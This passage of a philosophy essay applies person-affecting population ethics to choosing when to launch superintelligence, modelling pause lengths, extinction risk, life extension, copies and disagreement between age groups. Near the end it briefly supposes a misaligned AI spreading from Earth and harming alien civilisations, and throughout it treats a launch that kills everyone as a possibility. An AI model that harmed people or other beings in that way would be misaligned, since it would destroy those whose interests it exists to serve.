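One way to resist the argument is to reject its account of identity. Wolf argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that the criteria for identifying a person across possible worlds are too vague to support such fine distinctions. On the coarser account he prefers, the same child can be born impaired or healthy, so the non-identity problem does not arise. If a couple's first child would be the same person whether they conceived her this year or after a pause, necessitarians would have to count much of the next generation. But this account helps less when the policy prevents the couple from meeting, and more of the couples would be different with each generation.

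### Who still counts

On the standard account of identity, a necessitarian counts everyone alive now and two groups of future people. The first is the roughly 100 million children already conceived and due in the next nine months. The second is children whose conception the policy will not have disturbed. If the share of conceptions disturbed rose steadily to 100% over ten years, this second group would number about 650 million. Together, the two groups would add about 9% to the eight billion people alive today.

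Counting these young children hardly affects the best launch date. They are unlikely to die in the next decade or two, so the best date for them is later than for most people. But suppose risk falls 10% a year and people now alive die at the more realistic rate of 1% a year. Even if the children die at a fifth of the average rate, counting them lowers the risk at the best launch date only from about 8% to about 7.5%. If the pace decision changes the identities of all newborns within a year, the effect of counting these children is too small to matter.

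The possibility of extinction can rule out counting even these children. Suppose a baby is due in three months. She will be born if there is a pause, but not if developers launch a superintelligence today and it kills everyone. Because she does not exist under both options, a strict necessitarian ignores her. A more careful version of the view counts whoever would exist under both options, given how an immediate launch would in fact go. If it would go well, she lives either way, so her gains from getting superintelligence sooner count in favour of launching. If it would kill everyone, she lives only under the pause, so the life she loses does not count against launching. This version counts what she could gain from an early launch but not what she could lose, so it favours launching early slightly more than presentism does.

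Necessitarians and presentists disagree much more clearly about decisions that nobody notices. Parfit imagines a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. He assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. They are therefore victims in the ordinary sense, and a necessitarian counts them while a presentist does not. An AI engineer who overlooks a flaw in power grid software that will lie dormant for twenty years is in a similar position.

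Parfit's two-century version is hard to reconcile with MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, however. If driving to buy milk can change who is born, so can checking a tank, because the technician would go home a few minutes later. Over two centuries, the people killed would probably never have existed if he had checked it. The difference between the two views is therefore clearest for hidden harms over a decade or two. The pace of AI is public and affects nearly everyone, and in that case the two views count almost the same people.

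### More options, fewer people

If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the sets of people who would ever exist under three policies, a necessitarian counts only the people in their overlap, E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃. Adding a fourth policy can remove people from the overlap but never add anyone. People alive when we choose always stay in it, because they exist under every policy, even one that kills them the next day. So the more varied the options are, the closer necessitarianism comes to presentism.

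Suppose the options are a one-year pause and a ten-year pause, which do not differ until the first year is over. The roughly 130 million children born in that year exist under both options, so they all count. If we add the option of an immediate launch that would certainly go well, about 30 million of them no longer count, because they have not yet been conceived and the launch would change which children are conceived. If the immediate launch might instead kill everyone within days, almost all 130 million no longer count on the strict version of the view, because they would never be born if it did.

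On this view, adding an immediate launch to the list of options excludes next year's babies even from the comparison between a one-year and a ten-year pause. This makes the view easy to manipulate, because an official who wanted to exclude those babies could add an immediate launch even if nobody would ever choose it. It is hard to believe that the interests of 130 million children lose their importance because someone has added a reckless option.

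### What we may do to later generations

Parfit's Risky Policy case shows what follows when later people do not count. A community chooses an energy source that slightly raises its standard of living for two centuries, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The victims' lives were still well worth living, and none of them would have existed under the safe policy. So the choice is not worse for anyone, and the community knows this.

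A rushed transition to advanced AI could have the same structure. Suppose that an early launch gives people alive today slightly longer lives than a later one would, but locks in institutions under which everyone born after 2100 has a life barely worth living. After a later launch, different people would be born in that period, and they would have wonderful lives. The early launch therefore makes no one born after 2100 worse off, so narrow views find that it wrongs none of them. Necessitarianism goes further and ranks the early launch as better, because the living gain from it and no one else counts. A necessitarian who also holds that we must choose the best option must conclude that the early launch is required.

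Parfit describes an even starker case in his last paper. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when we have all died. On the principle that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, this outcome is no worse than one in which history continues. A necessitarian would find a world in which people alive today live a thousand years and have no successors just as good as one in which they live the same thousand years and a million flourishing generations follow.

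Parfit tests whether such verdicts are acceptable with a choice between two medical programmes, only one of which we can afford. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child but can be cured with a simple treatment. In the second, they test women who are planning a pregnancy for a condition that would have the same effect but disappears if they wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would lead to 1,000 healthy children being born each year instead of 1,000 disabled children. But the first makes particular children healthier, while the second leads to different children being born. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. This fits what he calls the No Difference View, on which it does not matter morally whether a bad effect is worse for particular people or means that worse-off people exist instead of better-off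 ones. Others hold what he calls a Two-Tier View, on which the second kind of effect matters, but less. For AI, a great deal would depend on how much less, since later generations could vastly outnumber us.

Defenders of narrow views can reply that later people get their existence in return for the harm, and that a surgeon who scars your face to save your sight likewise does nothing wrong. Parfit answers with two fourteen-year-old girls who each have a child and give him a poor start in life. One could have waited and given a later child a better start. The other had an illness that would have made her sterile within a year, so she could only have had this child or none. The effects on the two children are the same, yet only the girl who could have waited seems open to criticism, because another child would have had a better life. Societies choosing the pace of AI are usually in her position,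 since they could also launch later.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts the narrow verdicts, including that choosing the risky energy policy would not be wrong, though he admits this is hard to believe. As Parfit reports his argument, we think it permissible not to give an aid agency the small sum that would save a distant child, even though giving would be better, so we are not always required to prevent things from going much worse. Parfit replies that making things go much worse is wrong when some alternative would not be worse for anyone, would violate no one's rights and would have no other moral flaw.

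Parfit's principle is persuasive, but it does not condemn a rush to launch AI that saves lives now at the expense of later generations, because a pause is worse for people who die during it and whom a successful launch would have saved. It does condemn a careless launch when a careful one would have been just as quick. To condemn the rush, we would have to weigh the deaths of living people against the quality of life of people who need never exist, and on narrow views there is nothing to weigh against those deaths.

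Parfit worried about how people would use the argument that we can care less about the remote effects of social policies. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes him saying near the end of the 1983 paper that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument".

### Comparing policies two at a time

Comparativism fixes the problem with the 130 million babies because it compares each pair of options separately. When we compare a one-year pause with a ten-year pause, the babies born in the first year of either pause count, whatever other options are available.

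This adds very few people back into the comparison. Policies that differ for a decade or two will share almost none of the people born after that, so every comparison still leaves out later generations. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, describes an energy policy that slightly benefits present people but makes future people miserable, when the alternative would lead to different future people with very good lives. Strict comparativism, which gives no weight to people who exist in only one of the two outcomes, ranks the harmful policy as better. A version that also counts future misery avoids this result, but it still prefers that policy if the future lives under it are barely worth living instead of miserable.

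Comparing options in pairs also creates a new problem, because the rankings can be circular. Arrhenius shows this with three partly overlapping populations, and pauses of different lengths can produce the same pattern. The figures below are invented totals of well-being.

| | Launch now | One-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 100 | 102 | 99 |
| Children born in the first year of either pause | never born | 5 | 10 |

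Only people alive now exist under both an immediate launch and a one-year pause, so only they count, and the pause wins by 102 to 100. The ten-year pause beats the one-year pause by 109 to 107, because the children also count and have more to lose from an early launch. But the children don't count when the ten-year pause is compared with launching now, and launching now wins by 100 to 99, so every option is worse than one of the others.

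People alive now outnumber a single year's births by about sixty to one. If safety improves by 10% a year, the children's interest in a longer pause is several times too small to produce a circle like this in the timing model. But such circles are still possible in principle, so comparativism is incomplete as a guide to action. Thornley notes that its defenders usually add a rule for choices with three or more options. Arrhenius also discusses a proposal from the philosopher Julian Savulescu to count everybody's welfare and treat it as an extra harm when people are worse off than they could have been. One version of this gives each outcome a single value and so avoids circles, but it implies that additional happy lives make the world better, which person-affecting views were meant to avoid.

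### Amy, Bobby and three AI policies

Many philosophers have come to accept the narrow verdict that we may create the worse-off of two possible people. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* therefore tests narrow views with a harder case, Expanded Non-Identity, in which we can create Amy with well-being 1, Bobby with well-being 100, or both with well-being 10 each.

To apply this to AI, suppose that clinics hold two stocks of a million frozen embryos, and that our choice of AI policy determines which of them become children. Frozen embryos allow the same child to be born under more than one policy, which would almost never happen with ordinary conception. Amy comes from one stock and Bobby from the other, and people alive now fare equally well under every policy.

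| Policy | Each child in Amy's group | Each child in Bobby's group |
|---|---|---|
| Fast launch | 1 | never born |
| Slow launch | never born | 100 |
| Middle course | 10 | 10 |

If only the fast and slow launches are available, narrow views permit either. When the middle course is added, these views must imply some verdict on each of the three options, and Thornley argues that every possible answer is implausible.

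They could say that the fast launch is still permissible. But the middle course is better for everyone who would exist after a fast launch, everyone it adds has a good life, and all of them are equally well off. Choosing the fast launch means leaving a million people with lives barely worth living when we could have made them ten times better off and given another million people decent lives. A defender might say that the middle course harms Bobby, who would have had 100 after a slow launch. Thornley replies that this is a reason to choose the slow launch, not the fast one, in which Bobby does not exist.

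They could say instead that the middle course is permissible. But then we may reduce Bobby's well-being from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life. Person-affecting views are supposed to protect people from this kind of sacrifice, and here even total utilitarianism forbids it, since the slow launch produces five times as much well-being. The defence is that we may make Bobby's life much worse because he need not exist, since a fast launch is also an option. Thornley finds this unconvincing, because Bobby exists in both the slow launch and the middle course, and the middle course is far worse for him. Having a further option in which he is never born does not seem to make that harm acceptable.

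The remaining possibility is that only the slow launch is permissible. Thornley thinks this verdict is right, but narrow views cannot easily explain it. They permit the fast launch when the slow one is the only alternative, but here they would forbid it because a middle course has been added, even though they forbid the middle course too. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry. The result would be worse in politics, because a government that wanted a fast launch could make it permissible by getting the middle course removed from the agenda.

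A defender can say that the middle course matters because it shows that a fast launch harms Amy, who could have had 10 instead of 1. But the slow launch is no better for her, since she never lives. Her complaint about a poor life would make it wrong to give her any life, even though the life is worth living. The same reasoning can forbid having twins. Suppose parents could have no children, twins with 99 and 100, or the same twins with 100 and 99. Whichever way they divide their attention, one twin is worse off than she could have been. If that counts against having them, and their good lives do not count in favour, the parents should have neither.

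The views described so far give different results in this test. Necessitarianism permits all three policies, because no future person exists under every one of them, so it leads to the first two implausible results. If the middle course and the slow launch were the only options, Bobby would count and necessitarianism would require the slow launch. Adding the fast launch means he no longer counts, which makes it permissible to harm him by taking the middle course, just as adding a reckless launch did for next year's babies. Comparativism does better if we add the rule that we may choose any unbeaten option. The middle course beats the fast launch because it is better for Amy, and the slow launch beats the middle course because it is better for Bobby, so only the slow launch is unbeaten. Harm-minimisation views also require the slow launch, because it is the only policy under which nobody is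 worse off than she could have been. Comparativism and harm-minimisation views then need an explanation of why the availability of the middle course makes the fast launch wrong.

This last answer seems the least bad. Defenders of comparative views already accept that what an option does to people can depend on what else was possible. They can also say that real AI policies will rarely pose this problem, because if two policies differ for long, almost nobody born later would exist under both. But the test still weakens the case for permitting a rush. If a fast launch is wrong in the three-way choice, it is not wrong for Amy's sake, because she has a life worth living only if we launch fast or take the middle course. It is not wrong for Bobby's sake either, because then it would also have been wrong when the slow launch was the only alternative. The most natural explanation is that the slow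 launch leads to much better lives, which is equally true when there are only two policies to choose from.

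## When the decision is made again every year

Any real pause will come up for review, and by then the population will have changed. At 130 million births a year, about 1.3 billion children will be born in the first ten years of a pause that starts in 2026. Presentists deciding in 2026 ignore all of these children, and necessitarians ignore many of them. At a review in 2036, both will count them, because the children will exist by then regardless of the next decision.

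### Does the wait start again?

A commenter on Bostrom's forum post saw a possible regress here. Suppose the people alive always have 40 years left on average, and this year's calculation gives an optimal wait of three years. Next year's calculation should give three years again, and so on every year, so nobody ever launches.

In the basic model this does not happen, because the risk has changed even though the life expectancy has not. The rule for people alive today was to launch once the risk has fallen to a fixed level P, and nothing that determines P changes from one year to the next. If the risk starts at p₀ and the review takes place after s years, the risk by then is p₀e^(−rs), and the remaining wait is

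(1/r) × ln(p₀e^(−rs)/P) = (1/r) × ln(p₀/P) − s

This is the original wait minus the s years already passed. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, P is 18.6% and the reviews go as follows.

| Year of review | Risk of launching then | Best remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 9.4 years |
| 2027 | 45% | 8.4 years |
| 2031 | 29.5% | 4.4 years |
| 2035 | 19.4% | 5 months |
| 2036 | 17.4% | none |

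Each yearly review before the launch gives the same date in 2036. People born in the meantime don't change it, because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying in a given year, so a newborn and a 90-year-old both have a life expectancy of 40 more years. Discounting at a constant rate changes P, but P still stays the same from year to year. Even when the best wait was 142 years, the people alive at the end of it would agree with the date.

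A review can still move the date for good reasons. If a system fails its tests, or research goes more slowly than expected, the remaining wait gets longer. That change comes from new information and would happen even if nobody had been born or died in the meantime.

The regress returns under one of Bostrom's refinements, a rule for the diminishing value of extra years that counts only the years after the decision. The first few days are worth an enormous amount per day, because the value of the total rises very steeply from zero. With a 20% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, his table gives a best wait of 3.1 days. Anyone who restarts the count after three days gets the same answer. A century later, with the risk at about 18%, the recommended wait would still be about two days. Restarting the count causes this problem, and measuring each person's years from a fixed point, such as her birth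 or the original decision, removes it.

### What 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds want

The agreement between successive populations depends on a constant death rate, but real death rates rise steeply with age. The model uses a yearly death rate of 0.07% for everyone after a successful launch. If that is instead the rate at age 20 and, for simplicity, the rate doubles every ten years, it reaches 2.3% at age 70. A 70-year-old could then expect about 17 more years, and a 20-year-old about 58.

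The formula for the acceptable risk still works if we put in the death rate m that a person will face on the date of launch:

P = (m − m₁)/(m + r)

As someone ages, m rises, and so does the risk she should accept. Meanwhile, safety research lowers the actual risk. Her best date is when the two are equal. If the actual risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this happens after 6.6 years for people now aged 70 and after about 26 years for people now aged 20.

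| | Launch now | Launch after 6.6 years | Launch after 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 25% | 3.3% |
| Expected remaining years, age 70 | 700 | 870 | 270 |
| Expected remaining years, age 20 | 700 | 1,050 | 1,310 |

The disagreement between young and old is much wider than any that came from varying the discount rate, and the old have more to lose. If the launch came on the date the young prefer, each 70-year-old would lose about 600 expected years, because four in five of them would die before it. Each 20-year-old would lose about 260 if it came on the date the old prefer. A presentist who counted equal numbers of both would wait about 11 years, which neither group would choose for itself.

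People may not vote according to these interests. Bostrom notes that, apart from concern for their grandchildren, old people might want a later date because they think the risk is higher or because they care about generations not yet born.

### A population that stays young

The people alive in 2026 differ from the population of a later year in the same way that old people differ from young people. By 2036, everyone alive in 2026 will be ten years older, but the population will also include the children born since.

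At the more realistic death rate of 1% a year, people alive in 2026 do best if AI is launched around 2044, when the risk is 8%. By then, roughly 6.9 billion of them would still be alive, along with about 2.2 billion people born since 2026. If the younger group dies at 0.2% a year, the average death rate is 0.8%, the same as today. A population with that death rate should wait until the risk falls to 6.4%, two years later.

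The people of 2026 choose to launch in 2044, but if each later population decides for itself, the launch comes in 2046. The delay grows no longer because the average death rate of the whole population stays at 0.8% in this calculation. If birth rates keep falling, later populations will be older than today's, and the delay could shrink or the launch could come before 2044.

Moving the launch from 2044 to 2046 also makes little difference to the people of 2026, reducing their expected remaining years by about 0.2%. The change in who is alive therefore makes the presentists of 2026 and 2044 disagree, but only slightly, as long as everyone alive has an equal say each time.

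### When the same age group is always in charge

In a footnote, Bostrom raises the more troubling possibility that a pause might last indefinitely. He starts with a person who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. People often discount the immediate future very steeply, and a society that did this could decide "not today" on every launch date it set. He notes that the same pattern could arise without anybody being inconsistent. The people with influence over the launch might always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, and so has an interest in waiting for decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group with its own reasons to wait will have replaced them.

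The table uses the death rates assumed above to show how far this could go. It compares the launch date that people of a given age in 2026 would choose for themselves with the result if people of that age made the decision every year.

| Age of those deciding | Best date for those of 2026 | Outcome if people of that age always decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | after 26 years, at 3.3% risk | no launch |
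| 50 | after 14 years, at 12% risk | after 23 years, at 4.5% risk |
| 70 | after 6.6 years, at 25% risk | after 10 years, at 17% risk |

Permanent rule by 20-year-olds is far-fetched, but it would produce exactly the same regress. A 20-year-old's chance of dying this year is about as low as it would be after a successful launch, so waiting a little longer never leaves her worse off, and it always makes the launch a little safer. The 20-year-olds of 2026 want to launch in 2052. Those of 2052 would postpone it by another 12 years, and those of 2064 by another seven.

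If 50-year-olds are always in charge, the launch does happen, but nine years later than the 50-year-olds of 2026 wanted. For most governments and company boards, a long delay like this is more realistic than an endless one. The endless delay also depends on assuming that a launch would bring only longer life. If life afterwards were twice as good, and people discounted the future at 3% a year, a permanent government of 20-year-olds would launch after about 14 years, once the risk had fallen to 11%.

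Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite postponement, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. He points out that a company using up its lead to take extra precautions can pause only until a rival catches up. An internationally agreed prohibition has no such limit, and he thinks it more likely to become a permanent ban. But competition is a poor remedy for the disagreement between age groups. It stops the young from postponing the launch forever by taking the decision away from everyone, and a race between companies does not tend to end on a date that suits the old, the young or the population as a whole.

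### Binding later decision-makers, or deferring to them

If the presentists of 2026 foresee all this, they could try to bind their successors, for instance with a treaty that requires a launch as soon as the risk falls to 8%. This would be better than a treaty that fixed a launch date, because the launch could be delayed if testing showed more risk than expected.

A binding treaty would lose its presentist justification by 2044, when the 2.2 billion people it ignored will be alive and facing an 8% chance of death. Presentism will then tell the government to count them and wait two more years. The view therefore recommends signing the treaty in 2026 and breaking it in 2044. A presentist can reply that governments should keep their promises, but that reply relies on the ethics of promising rather than on presentism. The promise is also an odd one, because the people of 2026 would have made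 it to themselves at the expense of people who had no part in it. The people of 2026 would also gain very little from it, since a delay to 2046 harms them so little.

They could instead defer, and leave each later population to make its own choice. This suits presentism best, because nobody has to act for a population fixed years earlier. The drawback is that a group which expects its successors to wait too long has a reason to launch too early. Suppose the 70-year-olds hold power in 2026 and must hand it over next year to the 20-year-olds, who will wait until 2052. The old can expect 270 more years if they hand over the decision and 700 if they launch today at a 50% risk of killing everyone, so they should launch today. Yet both groups would do better with a launch in 2033, which gives the old 870 expected years and the young 1,050. If the young could credibly promise to launch in 2033,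 the old would have no reason to rush, so deference works badly without a way to bind successors.

Deference also assumes that there will be somebody to defer to. Another commenter on Bostrom's post objects that the same analysis, applied to any earlier generation, would have advised it to "gamble everything on extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and would probably have led to extinction long ago. The basic formula supports this. Suppose that people three centuries ago, with an average of 40 years left to live, had an elixir that would either kill everyone or let everyone live for 1,400 years. If it had a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that chance fell by only 0.1% a year, the acceptable risk would have been 93%, so they should have taken it at once, leaving later generations no chance to reconsider.

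Bostrom replies to this kind of criticism that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each component implies. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not help a presentist who wants the view to settle the question by itself.

By contrast, an impersonal planner does not face this problem of changing membership. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch depends on how the danger of a launch compares with the background danger of other catastrophes, regardless of who is alive. Later planners with the same information would reach the same answer.

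### Counting them from the start

The remaining option is for the planner in 2026 to count everyone who will be alive on launch day. That planner would choose 2046 immediately, and later populations would have no reason to change the date.

Presentists cannot easily accept this and remain presentists. They ignore a child who will be born in 2035 because she is not alive now. If she already matters because she will be alive at the launch, then not being alive now is not a good reason to leave her out, and we need another reason to leave out a child born in 2050, who will live with the results. Necessitarians have a further difficulty, because their view leaves out many of these children until they are conceived.

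The group also depends on which launch date is chosen. About 2.2 billion people will be born before a launch in 2044 and about 2.5 billion before one in 2046. A planner comparing the two dates has to decide whether the extra 300 million count. If she counts the danger they will face but not the good lives they will have, their births become a reason to shorten the pause. If she counts both, she is treating the creation of happy people as a benefit, and person-affecting views deny that it is one.

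## If people alive today could live for millennia or be copied

In the timing model, people alive today would live about 1,400 years after a successful launch, because accidents and violence would still kill them eventually. Bostrom considered far longer lives two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which weighs what would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. He argued that for a total utilitarian, safety matters much more than speed, because the stars will shine for billions of years and extinction would lose nearly everything people could do with them.

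For a person-affecting utilitarian, extinction cuts about 40 years from the life of each person alive today. It also destroys any chance that some of them will live long enough to share in the settlement of space. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put that chance below, say, 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. The benefit would have to be more than wealth, because Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might expand our minds and prolong our lives to perhaps billions of subjective years, and a 1% chance of a billion years equals ten million years in expectation. On these assumptions, the person-affecting utilitarian has two aims, to prevent extinction and to help living people survive until that future, and Bostrom called the second "equally important".

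Some writers have since used this to challenge the idea that necessitarians can ignore the far future. Almost everyone born long after a decision about AI is a contingent person, because the decision changes who is born. But necessary people might still account for most of the expected value. They could live for a very long time, exist in vast numbers in distant civilisations, or each be copied into many people.

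### Why the best date barely moves

In the timing model, a prize a thousand times larger does not make haste a thousand times more urgent. The table uses the original death rate of 2.5% a year and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Expected life after a good launch | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
| 200 years | 15.3% | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
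| 10,000 years | 19.1% | 9.1 years |
| No limit | 19.2% | 9.1 years |

Extending life from 60 years to 1,400 halves the wait, while extending it from 1,400 years to eternity shortens the wait by about three months. With the more realistic death rate of 1% a year, the same step raises the risk at launch from 8.0% to 8.7% and cuts the wait from 17.3 years to 16.6.

In the balance that sets the best date, the danger of dying before the launch and the gain from a safer launch both grow in proportion to the length of life afterwards. Only the ordinary life lived while waiting does not, and it becomes negligible as that length grows. What remains is

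m₀(1 − P) = rP, so P = m₀/(m₀ + r)

A person in this position wants only the best chance of reaching the long life, which is her chance of being alive at the launch times the chance that the launch goes well. Once the risk has fallen to 19.2%, another year of waiting proportionally raises the second chance by about 2% and lowers the first by about as much. After 9.1 years, she has an 80% chance of being alive and the launch has an 81% chance of going well, so she has a 64% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 50% if developers launch at once. Because the two chances multiply, a 1% improvement in either does the same good, which gives Bostrom's "equally important" an exact sense. Mild risk aversion of the kind in his later paper also drops out in the limit.

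A small chance of an enormously long life matters a great deal to someone who otherwise expects little from AI. Suppose she thinks success would probably give her only 60 years, and would accept a 6.4% risk after waiting 19.5 years. If she adds a 1% chance of living a million years, her best wait falls to 9.1 years and the risk she accepts triples to 19.1%. That is a large change to base on a possibility she thinks is 99% likely to be false. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen admit that letting unlikely but enormous outcomes dominate a calculation may look like fanaticism. They reply that people who depart from expected value can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. I think this is a reason to be uneasy about the alternatives to expected value, but it does little to make a 19% risk of extinction look acceptable to someone who expects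 60 years.

Anti-ageing medicine alone would let people live for centuries. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that someone who kept the yearly death rate of Americans aged 30, 0.13%, would have a life expectancy of about 770 years and a 27% chance of living for 1,000, but almost no chance of living for 10,000. Much longer lives would probably need uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. Nobody knows whether the simulation would be conscious.

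Even an endless simulated life might be worth less than it seems. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, a person may care less about her distant future because her memories and character will gradually be replaced. Suppose she keeps 99% of her psychology from each year to the next, and her concern shrinks in proportion. An endless life then counts for only as much as 99 years at full concern. In the timing model, this works like a 1% discount rate and lengthens the best wait from 9.1 years to 9.8.

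### What larger stakes do change

A permanent ban looks much worse if people would live longer after launch. If they would live for a million years, a person who maximises expected years of life would accept a 99.99% risk of extinction rather than never launch. The same person would still wait nine years if waiting made the launch safer.

Larger stakes also justify spending more on safety. In Jones's simple formula, a person with an ordinary lifespan should give up about 1.8% of her income to reduce a 1% risk. If survival brings 1,400 years instead of 40, and she values extra years at the diminishing rate used earlier, her life is worth about 14 times as much and the figure rises to 20%. At a million years it reaches 97%. That last figure is hard to take literally because the formula assumes that money keeps reducing the risk at the same rate however much people already spend, and because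 estimates of what a life is worth come from people who expect to die by about 80. Still, the direction is clear, while the same change in stakes moves the launch date by only three months.

Money can also be spent on preserving people who die before the launch. Cryonics stores a brain or body at a very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Scientists disagree about whether this could ever work, it may not preserve memories, and hardly anyone signs up. Its effect on timing would be large, though, because fewer people would be permanently lost during the wait. Suppose that each person who dies before a launch has a 50% chance of revival if the launch goes well. In the limit of very long lives, the best wait grows from 9.1 to 16.7 years and the risk at launch falls from 19.2% to 8.6%. A 10% chance of revival adds a year to the wait.

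Medicine that does not depend on advanced AI still lengthens the best wait in this limit. If it halved the death rate before launch, the best wait would be 14.7 years and the risk at launch 10.6%. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that people who stand to gain very long lives should fund life extension. They also conclude that these people should accept more risk from AI than longtermists who care about all future generations, because fast AI progress might bring life extension in time. But the more life extension succeeds without advanced AI, the weaker the case for accepting that extra risk.

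Uploading before a launch could serve the same purpose as cryonics if the scan were recent enough. On Gustafsson and Kosonen's account, a replica made from last year's scan continues the person who was scanned, but not the person who has lived on since.

### Necessary people on other worlds

Nothing we do can affect a civilisation 1,000 light years away for at least 1,000 years. Everyone living there when our influence first arrives will exist whatever we decide now, so a necessitarian must count them. After that, even stray radiation from Earth might change who is born there, so later generations become contingent. But if the people alive at first contact live long enough, our descendants could still reach and help them. The region our influence has reached keeps expanding, and after billions of years hundreds of billions of stars might lie within a century of first contact. Earth's future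 people would then matter to a necessitarian mainly as a means of helping these others.

Presentism and necessitarianism count almost the same people when the question is the pace of AI, but they can differ over aliens who will be born in a million years. A presentist ignores these aliens, while a necessitarian who counts them has a strong reason to wait. If they die at a rate of 1/1,400 a year, each year of delay on Earth postpones our help by a year, and that help would be worth far more than the life they have without it, then the best choice in the timing model is to wait 41 years, until the risk is 0.7%.

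We have no evidence that alien civilisations exist or that our descendants would do them any good, and Bostrom's 2026 paper sets aliens aside among its "arcane" considerations. If they do exist, a misaligned AI might spread from Earth and harm them, which is a further reason for caution.

### One person becoming two

Philosophers use the word "fission" for cases where one person becomes two people who each continue the original person's mental life. Thornley imagines a surgeon who can divide Anna's brain and place each half in a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both remember her life and carry on her stream of consciousness. If nobody divides her, her life contains 80 units of wellbeing. If the surgeon divides her, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 afterwards. Uploading would make fission easy, because a computer that can run one simulation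 of a person can run many.

The verdict of a person-affecting view depends on whether Lefty and Righty count as extra people. If fission is death, they do, because Anna ends at the split and two new people begin. Hard views then forbid the operation, and soft views merely permit it. Yet the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty had survived, she would have kept everything that matters in survival and gained a wonderful future, and it is hard to see how Righty's surviving as well could make that worse. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Hard views would forbid something that is better for Anna and good for everyone else, even though person-affecting views are supposed to be about how people fare.

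Counting only one of the two halves would be arbitrary, since they can be exactly alike. Thornley argues against the seemingly sensible compromise of counting each at half weight.

| | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The unequal split is better for Anna than no split, because 10 and then 90 as Lefty is more than the 80 she gets undivided, and Righty's decent life does not reduce that total. The equal split is better still, with a higher total shared more fairly. But at half weight the equal split scores only 70, so the compromise favours leaving Anna undivided.

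If fission is survival, Lefty and Righty both count in full, and the view has the problems that person-affecting views were meant to avoid. It can require us to divide people with wonderful lives into a great many people whose lives are barely worth living, or to create a new happy copy of one person before relieving the suffering of another. If people reproduced by splitting, as amoebae do, it could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for an eight-in-ten-million chance of a long future full of their own successors. Someone might reply that this last sacrifice is for our own benefit, but that does little to reassure Thornley, who is troubled by how large the sacrifice is and how small the chance of any return.

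Defenders could try to count both resulting people as necessary by adopting David Lewis's account of fission, on which two people share Anna's body from the start and the surgeon merely separates them. But on the standard version of that account, Righty exists only if the operation takes place, so Righty is not a necessary person. A revised version says that both people exist either way, but it gives the wrong verdict when lives are bad. Suppose Anna faces either a life worth −100 or an immediate split into two lives worth −99 each. The revised version rates the split as better for both people, although it nearly doubles the suffering.

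The choice between these accounts makes almost no difference to the launch date. If copies are survivors, people alive today have more to gain from a launch, but the limit of 19.2% still applies. If copying is death, the gain is whatever life people would have without it, so the 18.6% figure for 1,400 years applies again.

The choice matters much more for how good the world after launch has to be. On narrow views, a launch that locks in bad institutions for everyone born after 2100 wrongs none of them. But if much of the later population were copies of people alive today, and copies are survivors, those institutions would harm people who count on every view. The timing model leaves this out because it treats every successful launch as equally good. If each year of delay also made life after launch 1% better, then in the limit of very long lives the best wait would grow from 9.1 to 13.2 years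 and the risk at launch would fall to 12.5%. If each year made it at least 2.5% better, people alive today should keep waiting as long as the improvement lasted.

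## Children born during a pause: wide views

About 130 million children are born each year, equal to 1.6% of the people now alive, so a ten-year pause adds 1.3 billion children before the launch. Presentism and narrow views leave out all or nearly all of these children. Wide views can count them by treating each as the counterpart of a child who would be born under a different policy.

The method works well if both policies lead to the same number of births. If a launch now and a launch in ten years would both go well, parents would have roughly as many children in the coming decade either way, so we can ask which date gives those children better lives, whoever they are. But a launch that kills everyone also ends all births. Although wide views disregard which particular people are born, like other person-affecting views they are neutral about how many happy people there are, and extinction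 changes that number. Whether counting newborns favours haste or delay therefore depends on whether the children who are never born have lost anything.

### How wide views match people

Parfit imagines a woman, Clare, who can conceive a child now or wait two months. A child conceived now would have a disease that kills him at 40, while one conceived later would live to 80. Most people think Clare should wait, and the natural explanation is that waiting would be better for her child. But waiting would lead to a different child, so this is true only if "her child" means whichever child she ends up having.

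Caspar Hare builds a wide view on that looser sense of "her child". As Thornley reports, Hare argues that we should create the better-off of two possible children because the alternative would be worse for our child *de dicto*, meaning worse for whoever fits the description. In decisions about AI, the description would be something like "the children of 2030". Johann Frick reaches the same verdict through what he calls the Selection Requirement, which says that if we are choosing which of two people to create, we have reason to create the one for whom we can better meet the moral standard that will apply once she exists. Similarly, nobody has to make a promise, but anyone who does should make one she can keep.

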